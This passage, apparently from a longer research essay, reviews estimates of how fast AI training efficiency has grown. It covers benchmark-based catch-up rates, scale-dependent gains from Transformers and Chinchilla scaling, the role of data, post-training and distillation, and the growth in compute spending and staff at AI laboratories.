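| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |

The median across all levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted more was 57×, the source of the 60× in the title. Without the 30,000× at a score of 45, that average would be about 25×. The first model to reach 45 was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Grok 3 only partly explains the high rate at that level, though, because the rate stays above 1,000× without it.

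The median seems more believable. When a critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, were distorting the results, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. Scher's overall guess for the coming year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic, who considered the method unreliable, still forecast a reduction of about 13× over the next year for one score.

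Scher's figures measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. This may be easier than reaching it for the first time, because developers know it is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A catch-up rate of 20× therefore doesn't mean that better methods improve the best models as much as 20 times more compute would. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for judging the risk that small groups will copy a dangerous model, but it is probably too high for forecasting next year's best models.

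### Later estimates

Individual tests are hard to use over long periods, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 tests into a single scale. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test.

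They related capability, C, to training compute, F, with the formula

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability improves when a developer uses more compute with the same methods and data, and b measures how good the methods and data are. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes of model trained the same way. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute, so the central estimate of efficiency growth was 6× a year.

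The estimated gain is very sensitive to the slope, k. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a slope of 0.20 implies a gain of 4.5× a year, and a slope of 0.12 implies 12×. The estimate was 4× for the Llama 2 family and 20× for the Llama 3.1 family, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Across the three families, the intervals ran from 1× (no progress) to 50×. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 6× figure in support of its estimate that effective compute grows about 10× a year.

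Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) studied progress in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that they found an efficiency gain of about 3.6× a year, with an interval from 2× to 37×.

Anson Ho reviewed these studies in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess was a gain of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He trusted none of the individual numbers much, but thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that such different approaches all gave gains of several times a year. He also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on the MMLU knowledge test. Based on how fast MMLU scores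 rise with compute, this implies a gain of 2 to 5× a year.

The most recent estimate, published by Tadepalli in October 2026, is lower, at about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. It is a weighted average of four earlier results. Tadepalli gave half of the weight to the falling price of running models, rather than training them, in order to estimate how many AI researchers a given stock of chips could run. Tadepalli divided the other half equally among the 2.7× for language models, Erdil and Besiroglu's result for vision, and an estimate of about 1.1× from Gundlach and colleagues that deliberately leaves out improvements whose value grows with scale. The new estimate is therefore lower mostly because it counts different things, and is not evidence that progress slowed in 2026.

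| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× (95%) |
| Scher | Catching up, from 2023–2025 data | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× (95%, across families) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3.6× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
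| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Running and training models | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

Ho's essay gives a much wider 95% interval for the 2.7× estimate, from 1.5× to 64×, after a recalculation with updated data. The intervals in the table overlap a lot, so the studies don't really contradict each other. They are consistent with both 3× and 6× a year.

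A rare direct comparison shows slower progress than most of these estimates. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a model trained with Karpathy's nanochat, a small program for training language models, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600× less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay on these growth rates, attributes about 6× of this to cheaper hardware, which leaves a gain of about 100×, or only 1.9× a year. But GPT-2's performance is now a very easy target, and Erdil and Besiroglu found in computer vision that easy targets make progress look slower.

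### Why the estimates are fragile

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it from hints about hardware, model size and training time. Mistakes are especially harmful when tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability level, because a model whose compute is badly underestimated becomes a record-holder. Early versions of Scher's analysis estimated that this minimum fell by around 200× a year, partly because the entries for two models were wrong. Missing models can also distort the rate. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first to reach Grok 3's level, but Scher had no good estimate of its compute. If o1 used less than Grok 3, including it would have made the later fall in compute look less steep.

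There are also very few data points. The 2.1× at a score of 50 comes from two models released five weeks apart, and the slope behind the 6× estimate comes from twelve models. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

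Newer models may do well on a test because their developers trained them for that kind of test, or because the questions had leaked into their training data. Ho thinks this makes progress look somewhat faster than it is. The index Scher used includes tasks that require a model to use software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023. GPT-4 therefore scores low partly because it lacks a skill its developers weren't aiming for.

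Staff at AI companies have much better data than outsiders, but may count efficiency gains differently. The sceptical essay quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as guessing in 2025 that efficiency was growing about 4× a year. For example, suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the share of their top speed that it can use from 60% to 40%, until its engineers get it back up to 60%. Staff may see this as a 1.5× gain from better software, while an outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. If the company reports the 1.5× and the outsider also counts all the extra chips, the same gain is counted twice.

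A more fundamental problem is that compute and methods improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. When Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from all their models instead of from the Llama families, their central estimate fell from 6× to 2.7× a year. They consider this figure too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

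Whitfill raised a related objection to the formula used in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The formula assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, the formula attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute.

For example, suppose that compute grows 4× a year and methods improve by 3× a year, so effective compute grows 12×. Suppose also that, within any one year, laboratories with ten times the compute have methods twice as good. Ten times the compute then appears to have the effect of twenty times. Someone who uses this inflated effect to explain progress over the years will estimate that methods improved by only about 1.7× a year, instead of 3×. If laboratories with ten times the compute have methods half as good, the same calculation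 gives about 8.7× a year.

Either case is plausible. Rich companies can hire the best researchers, but the critic who wanted to leave out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B thought that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. According to Ho's essay, Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the published one. On a logarithmic scale, that would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Estimating the slope within one family of models avoids the problem, since the methods are the same throughout, but the result then depends on a handful of models from one company.

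Both methods also usually assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that this assumption is wrong for some of the most important improvements.

### Post-training

The 2.7× estimate is based only on how well models predict text. Post-training can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions, so this estimate leaves out a growing part of the progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) offers informal guesses that overall efficiency grew about 4.5× a year between 2023 and 2025, and that growth measured by prediction alone may have fallen below 3× a year because companies had moved their efforts to post-training and better data.

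Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that it improved early reasoning models' scores on tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems) about as much as 10 times the pre-training compute would have. The gain is probably smaller on tasks that need little reasoning.

A single gain of this size raises a short trend much more than a long one. Spread over two years, a 10× gain multiplies each year's growth by 3.2. Combined with 2.7× a year from pre-training, this would give about 8.5× a year, close to Ho's best guess. Spread over ten years, the same gain multiplies each year's growth by only about 1.26. Studies of 2023 to 2025 may therefore find faster growth than studies of the whole decade because they happen to cover the arrival of reasoning models. The high rate would continue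 only if researchers kept finding improvements this large.

Measuring a trend would require knowing how much compute companies use in post-training, and they publish very little about it. Anthropic has informally estimated efficiency gains in post-training at 3× a year, but offered no reasoning. Scher counted mainly pre-training compute, assuming that post-training added less than 10% for most of the models. This assumption is becoming less accurate. OpenAI reported that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as its predecessor, o1. Redwood Research guesses that o3's reinforcement learning alone took about as much compute as all of GPT-4's pre-training. If a model uses as much compute in post-training as in pre-training, counting only pre-training makes it look twice as efficient as it is.

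Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen3 model came out seven and a half months later and took about a tenth of the compute to train, which would be a 40× gain in training efficiency per year. The two were about equally capable before post-training, but afterwards the Qwen3 model, which had learned to reason, was clearly better. It was also more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token but wrote many more tokens to reach an answer.

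## Where the efficiency gains came from: new designs, larger scale or better data

The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency grew 10× a year over that time, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not that different. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that a few design changes became more valuable as training runs grew.

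### What single changes in design are worth

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million weights, and replaced one component at a time with an older one. They then measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200).

| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Normalising the numbers before each block of calculations instead of after it | 1.87× |
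| AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of a simpler way of adjusting the weights | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of words | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A newer learning rate schedule | under 1.05× |

The gains from separate changes overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues undid every change except AdamW, to get something like the Transformer of 2017, the modern network was only 1.33× as efficient as the old one. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55×. They compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T, so swapping single parts exaggerates how much each new part contributed. The size of the overlap is uncertain, though, because the 1.33× comes from curves fitted through networks of many sizes, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×, which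 is much closer to 3.55×.

Moving from an LSTM to the early Transformer improved efficiency about 6× in these tiny networks, bringing the total for all the tested changes to 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by rough figures from other studies for changes they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result was about 76×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

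### Methods with steeper curves

A single number can describe a new method's advantage over an old one only if the two methods' performance curves are parallel. Suppose an old method scores 20 on a test with 10^18 FLOP and gains 4 points each time compute grows tenfold, while a new method scores 24 with the same compute and gains 5 points per tenfold increase.

| Compute used by the new method | Its score | Compute the old method needs for that score | Gain |
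| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 24 | 10^19 | 10× |
| 10^20 | 34 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 32× |
| 10^22 | 44 | 10^24 | 100× |

If the old method also gained 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the efficiency gain would be 6.3× in every row, because the old method would need a little less compute to make up the first 4 points. With the new method's steeper curve, the gain grows tenfold from the first row to the last. Compute budgets have grown by 4.1× a year, and at that rate it takes about six and a half years to get from the first row to the last. Someone who compares each year's models with the old method will find that efficiency improved by about 1.4× a year, even though nobody invented anything during that time.

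To test whether real methods behave like this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, the largest with 20 to 30 million weights, on text from the web. They subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so doubling the compute removes 4.5% of an LSTM's remaining loss and 6.2% of a Transformer's. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage, measured as how many times as much compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The advantage was 7.9× at one level of loss and 29× at a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77×.

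The early Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. The components in the first table therefore seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

The change from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and data also became more valuable with scale. Kaplan's rule works reasonably well for small training runs but gets worse as runs grow. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake survived for two years partly because it wasted so little compute until training runs became huge. The formula assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

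Gundlach and colleagues extended all these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000× gain to be explained. (Much of the commentary uses the figure of 6,930× from the first version of the paper.) For networks trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total is only about 20×, less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law would give. A university group that never got bigger machines would have seen little of the rapid progress seen at large companies.

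The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings, but not all of that share can be credited to compute, because the Transformer had to be invented and was already about six times as efficient as an LSTM in tiny networks. That sixfold advantage accounts for 2.6 of the 8.5 doublings in the 352× gain. The other 5.9 appeared only as training runs grew.

The 88% may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs save a factor of two at any scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies in which the saving grew with compute. The estimated saving was 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but both are evidence against a constant 2×.

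### Efficiency compared with what?

If a method's value depends on scale, the rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year and changes nothing else. LSTMs improve more slowly with scale, so they fall further behind each year. When the developer's compute grows 4.1× in a year, an LSTM's must grow about 6.7× to match the improvement, so efficiency measured against LSTMs grows by 63% a year. A dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, needs only the same 4.1× growth. The mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, so efficiency measured against dense Transformers doesn't grow.

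Both numbers are right. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much worse off the field would be today without the Transformer. But it provides almost no evidence about whether researchers are still finding better methods, so a forecaster who treats the 63% as a rate of discovery will expect new ideas that may never come.

How much this distorts the published rates depends on how people measure them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with recent ones every few months. An old method would then drop out of the comparison before its disadvantage grows much, so scale-dependence would barely inflate the result. If so, the companies' internal figures are a better guide to the pace of discovery than anything measured from 2012. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would test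 this guess.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs used at most about 10^17 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend a line by five orders of magnitude to get their estimate for 2023. Over that distance, small errors in the slope change the estimate greatly. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger than they measured, with the losses at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total gain would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The match with 22,000× is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right explanation. Their conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because it holds throughout that range.

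If settings matter as much as Melis and colleagues found in 2017, I would worry more about how the LSTMs were tuned.

Researchers have spent years working out how best to scale Transformers but hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both in the same way, but they admit that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long believed that Transformers needed the Adam optimizer, until careful tuning brought an older method close to it. On the other hand, every network in these experiments read passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the value of components designed for long texts.

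Other studies give mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite one on speech that also found Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do, and several that found little difference between designs in how fast they improve with scale.

### What the published rates measure

Byrnes compares three estimates that seem to agree: the eight-month halving time from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year, and a study of prices, also led by Gundlach, which found that running a model of a given quality takes about 3× less compute each year. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence. In his view, the halving time mostly reflects the growing value of the switch to Transformers, Amodei's figure counts some hardware improvements twice, and the drop in compute needed to run models comes mainly from distillation.

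Leaving out the Transformer and Hoffmann's correction, he guesses that better learning methods improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. Engineers also make programs run faster on particular chips, but he expects those gains to reach a limit, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

One reader objected to his account of the first figure, pointing out that the data behind it include many Transformers from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute. The reader argued that if later models had been no better than earlier ones of the same size, the formula should have shown no progress. That is true in principle, but the data are poorly suited to separating improvement over time from the effect of scale.

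Another reader listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may provide a 2× efficiency gain by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that most of these came after mid-2023, when the period studied ends. The finding that small changes add up to little may therefore not hold for later years.

Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and his numbers are guesses. To check whether they were plausible, he split nanochat's roughly 100-fold gain over GPT-2 into 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from faster programs and 8× from better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from a collection of educational pages, and the two are compared on a test of reasoning and knowledge.

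### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data was the main thing such studies leave out. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but perform far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge numbers of artificial problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, much like the questions used to test models. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more about things the tests don't measure, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

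He offered this as an impression from experience and proposed checking it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute. In September 2026 a two-person team published a version of this experiment. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The collections ran from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-based data, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to pick out the web pages most likely to improve a model. The team scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

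| Change from 2019 to 2025, at 10^19 FLOP | Gain | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better data | 12× | 1.51× |
| Better recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

Data contributed about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains, measured in doublings. The sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and a fixed effect for each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores, and the team concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

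The last row makes this less clear. If the gains were independent in terms of compute, they would multiply to 44×, about three times what the team measured. Starting from 2019, adding better data first gives 12×, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only about 1.25. Adding the recipe first gives 3.7×, and better data then multiplies that by about 4, which is nearly an even split. Data contributes more on average, but the "two-thirds" figure, like the Shapley values for vision models, depends on how credit is divided.

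The choice of tests also favours data. Training on carefully chosen educational text prepares models well for multiple-choice questions. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests barely cover those subjects. A programming test might have reversed that result. One reader thought the team should have compared how well the models predict text, but models trained on different collections are hard to compare that way.

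The team had other doubts. It tuned little besides the learning rate, and for OLMo-2 it used settings that the model's developers had already worked out for small models. It also thought that the main value of better recipes was probably in preventing failures in large training runs, rather than in efficiency. Many innovations make it possible to train bigger networks for longer without such failures, but experiments with small models don't measure this benefit, because large runs can break down in ways that small ones don't.

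### Does better data matter as much in large models?

The largest runs in the crossed experiment used about 50 million times less compute than the largest current pre-training runs. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give reason to think that filtering, one kind of data improvement, loses value with scale. They took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a vast public copy of the web, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half of the text and the strictest kept 2%. They trained models of many sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

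Small models did better on filtered text, but models with about 330 million weights or more did best on the unfiltered sample if they were trained for long enough. Even documents whose words had been shuffled helped the larger models, perhaps because they could still learn which words tend to occur together. Small models seem to waste their limited capacity on junk, whereas large ones can learn from it without forgetting what they learned from the rest.

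Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to the whole of a 240-trillion-token collection. They expect unfiltered data to beat data from a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is some 2,000 times their best estimate for the largest current runs, 5 × 10^26, so filters should remain useful for years. But the 12× gain measured in small models is unlikely to apply unchanged to the biggest ones. It could also be too low, since companies generate artificial text and pay experts to write new material, and neither experiment tested those kinds of data.

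Ho gives a reason to think that data also matter at the largest scale. In the year before he wrote, the best models improved a lot although training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, unlike designs whose benefits depend on scale. He is less sure that data explain everything, because some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still find very fast progress.

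Neither study covers the most recent change. In late 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, before post-training, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the same data, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. The sample was small, and the losses alone don't show whether the recent improvement came from more compute, better designs or better data.

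### Distillation

Ho cites DistilBERT to show how large the savings from distillation can look. The model kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier Google language model, with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30× if one ignores the compute used to train BERT.

One of Byrnes's readers argued that distillation can't explain steady progress, because it should improve small models only once, when developers start using it. Byrnes replied that the large models keep improving, so a small model that learns from this year's best model will be better than one of the same size that learned from last year's. If he is right, some of the apparent efficiency of small models comes from the compute used earlier to train large ones.

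Distillation also speeds up the catch-up that Scher measured. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, estimates that smaller companies can multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of bigger models. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay from June 2026, takes the speed of catch-up as evidence that data drive progress, because anyone with access to a public model can collect its answers but not the tricks its developers used in training. Those tricks also spread, however, when researchers publish papers and change employers, which weakens the argument.

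### What happens to compute's share

Because some efficiency gains depend on scale, part of the credit for them belongs to compute rather than ideas. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Measured in doublings, the gain at constant compute is about half as large. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implied that training compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute and better methods 42%. If half of that 42% also came from larger training runs, compute's share rises to about 79%. This estimate is very rough, since it combines two studies of different periods and depends on the choice of 10^18 FLOP. It also leaves out any contribution compute made by enabling experiments.

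Attributing some of the efficiency gains to better data reduces the share attributed to network design without increasing the share attributed to training compute. Someone with a fixed supply of chips could have gained a great deal by using the newer text collections, at least with small models. But finding out which data are good takes compute. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in data look like the kind people find by training models on different collections and seeing which works best. Generating artificial data also takes compute.

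Better data also takes money and people. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data, each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, mostly from the large AI laboratories. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data, including simulated websites and programs in which models practise tasks.

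## Research spending, staff and chips since 2012

AI companies spend billions on good data and far more on compute. Their budgets have grown so fast since 2012 that most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, and the rest from better chips. It is harder to work out how much progress each extra dollar or researcher brings.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Training compute has grown 4 to 5× a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A developer can use more compute by spending more or by getting more computation for each dollar. For the leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports growth of 5× a year in training compute and 3.5× in training costs. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives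 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2×, close to the measured growth in compute. Larger budgets account for about 76% of the doublings in compute, and cheaper computation for about 24%.

Compute has grown 4 to 5× a year since 2010. If chips' performance per dollar rose by 49% a year throughout, larger budgets account for the remaining growth of 2.7 to 3.4× a year, or 71 to 75% of the doublings in compute. Chips may have improved more slowly before 2023. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.07 years, or rose by 40% a year, which would put the share of budgets at 76 to 79%. With chips improving by 49% a year, a developer with a fixed budget could use about 54 times as much compute after ten years. Growth of 4 to 5× a year would multiply compute by between one million and ten million over the same period.

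Epoch AI calculates the 49% by adding up the top speeds of the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. So in 2023, companies got more compute almost entirely by spending more. The measure counts one 16-bit calculation as equal to two 8-bit ones, so it leaves out what developers gain by training with less precise numbers.

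This split probably makes better chips look less important than they were. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast. To match 100,000 GB300s, a company would need 20 million P100s, plus the buildings, power and cables to run them together, and might not manage it at any price. Without better chips, companies could not have used such large budgets effectively.

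Part of the extra money paid for longer training runs. Epoch AI found that their length has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, so the rest of the growth in spending, about 2.5× a year, came from using more, or more expensive, chips at once. On that trend, runs will last nine months by around 2027. Much longer runs make little economic sense, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

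### Where the money comes from

Large technology companies build the data centres that hold most AI chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. That is 1.77 times as much money, and with 49% more performance per dollar it would buy about 2.6 times as much computing power. This is close to Epoch AI's finding that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. The match is partly luck, because not all of the money buys chips. Some goes on leases and power contracts for future data centres, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), which put the year's total at nearly $700 billion.

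Only a small part of this spending is for AI research. The leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI points out that this has let them expand faster than the total supply. Once they use most of the chips, they can expand only as fast as manufacturers increase production. Money may also run short. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that by the third quarter the four companies and Oracle would together be spending more on new buildings and equipment than their operations brought in.

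The best public figures for a single laboratory come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
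| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |

The third row is an estimate by Tom's Hardware, which subtracted the cost of serving customers and free users from the total. By this estimate, compute for research and training grew about fivefold in a year. Spending has kept rising since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×.

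Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so investors paid for nearly all of its compute. By the first half of 2026, revenue was almost twice the compute bill. Much of that revenue came from businesses that use Anthropic's models to write software, which earlier models did much less well. Compute is therefore partly a result of progress, since revenue from better models pays for more chips. Some of the money also returns to the companies that provided it. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud services. Such large commitments show that these companies expect progress to be profitable, but sales to outside customers are stronger evidence that it will be.

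### Staff

Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2 to 3× a year. One covers 2023 to 2025. The other, from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), covers OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024.

Both count all employees. Whitfill and Wu took their numbers from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from sales or office staff, and assumed that the proportions of each stayed the same. Those proportions probably changed once the companies had products to sell. If total staff grew 2.5× a year for two years while researchers fell from 70% to 50% of the total, the number of researchers would have grown only about 2.1× a year.

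Ben Cottier and co-authors estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The share today is hard to know. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, but it could not separate pay from other costs for Anthropic, by far the largest of the three. If a company spends a third of its budget on staff and the rest on compute, and headcount grows 2.5× a year while compute spending grows 3.5×, the staff share falls to about 15% in three years. To keep it at a third, average pay would have to rise by 40% a year. Competition for well-known researchers has raised pay, but probably not by that much for everyone, so the share has probably fallen.

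Researchers would still be important if their share of spending fell, because they decide which experiments to run. A company that spends billions on compute has good reason to pay for people who choose experiments well.

### What research compute pays for

Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Denain and Wu calculated the Z.ai and MiniMax figures by comparing spending in the companies' stock-market filings with the estimated cost of training the models released about three months later. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the training cost of the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, which is too low because the spending total still includes the experiments used to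 develop them.

Denain and Wu had expected companies trailing the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can read the leaders' papers, study their models or train on their outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's higher share fits the expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Knowing that a method works elsewhere may save fewer experiments than expected, because a company still has to find out how to make it work with its own data and chips.

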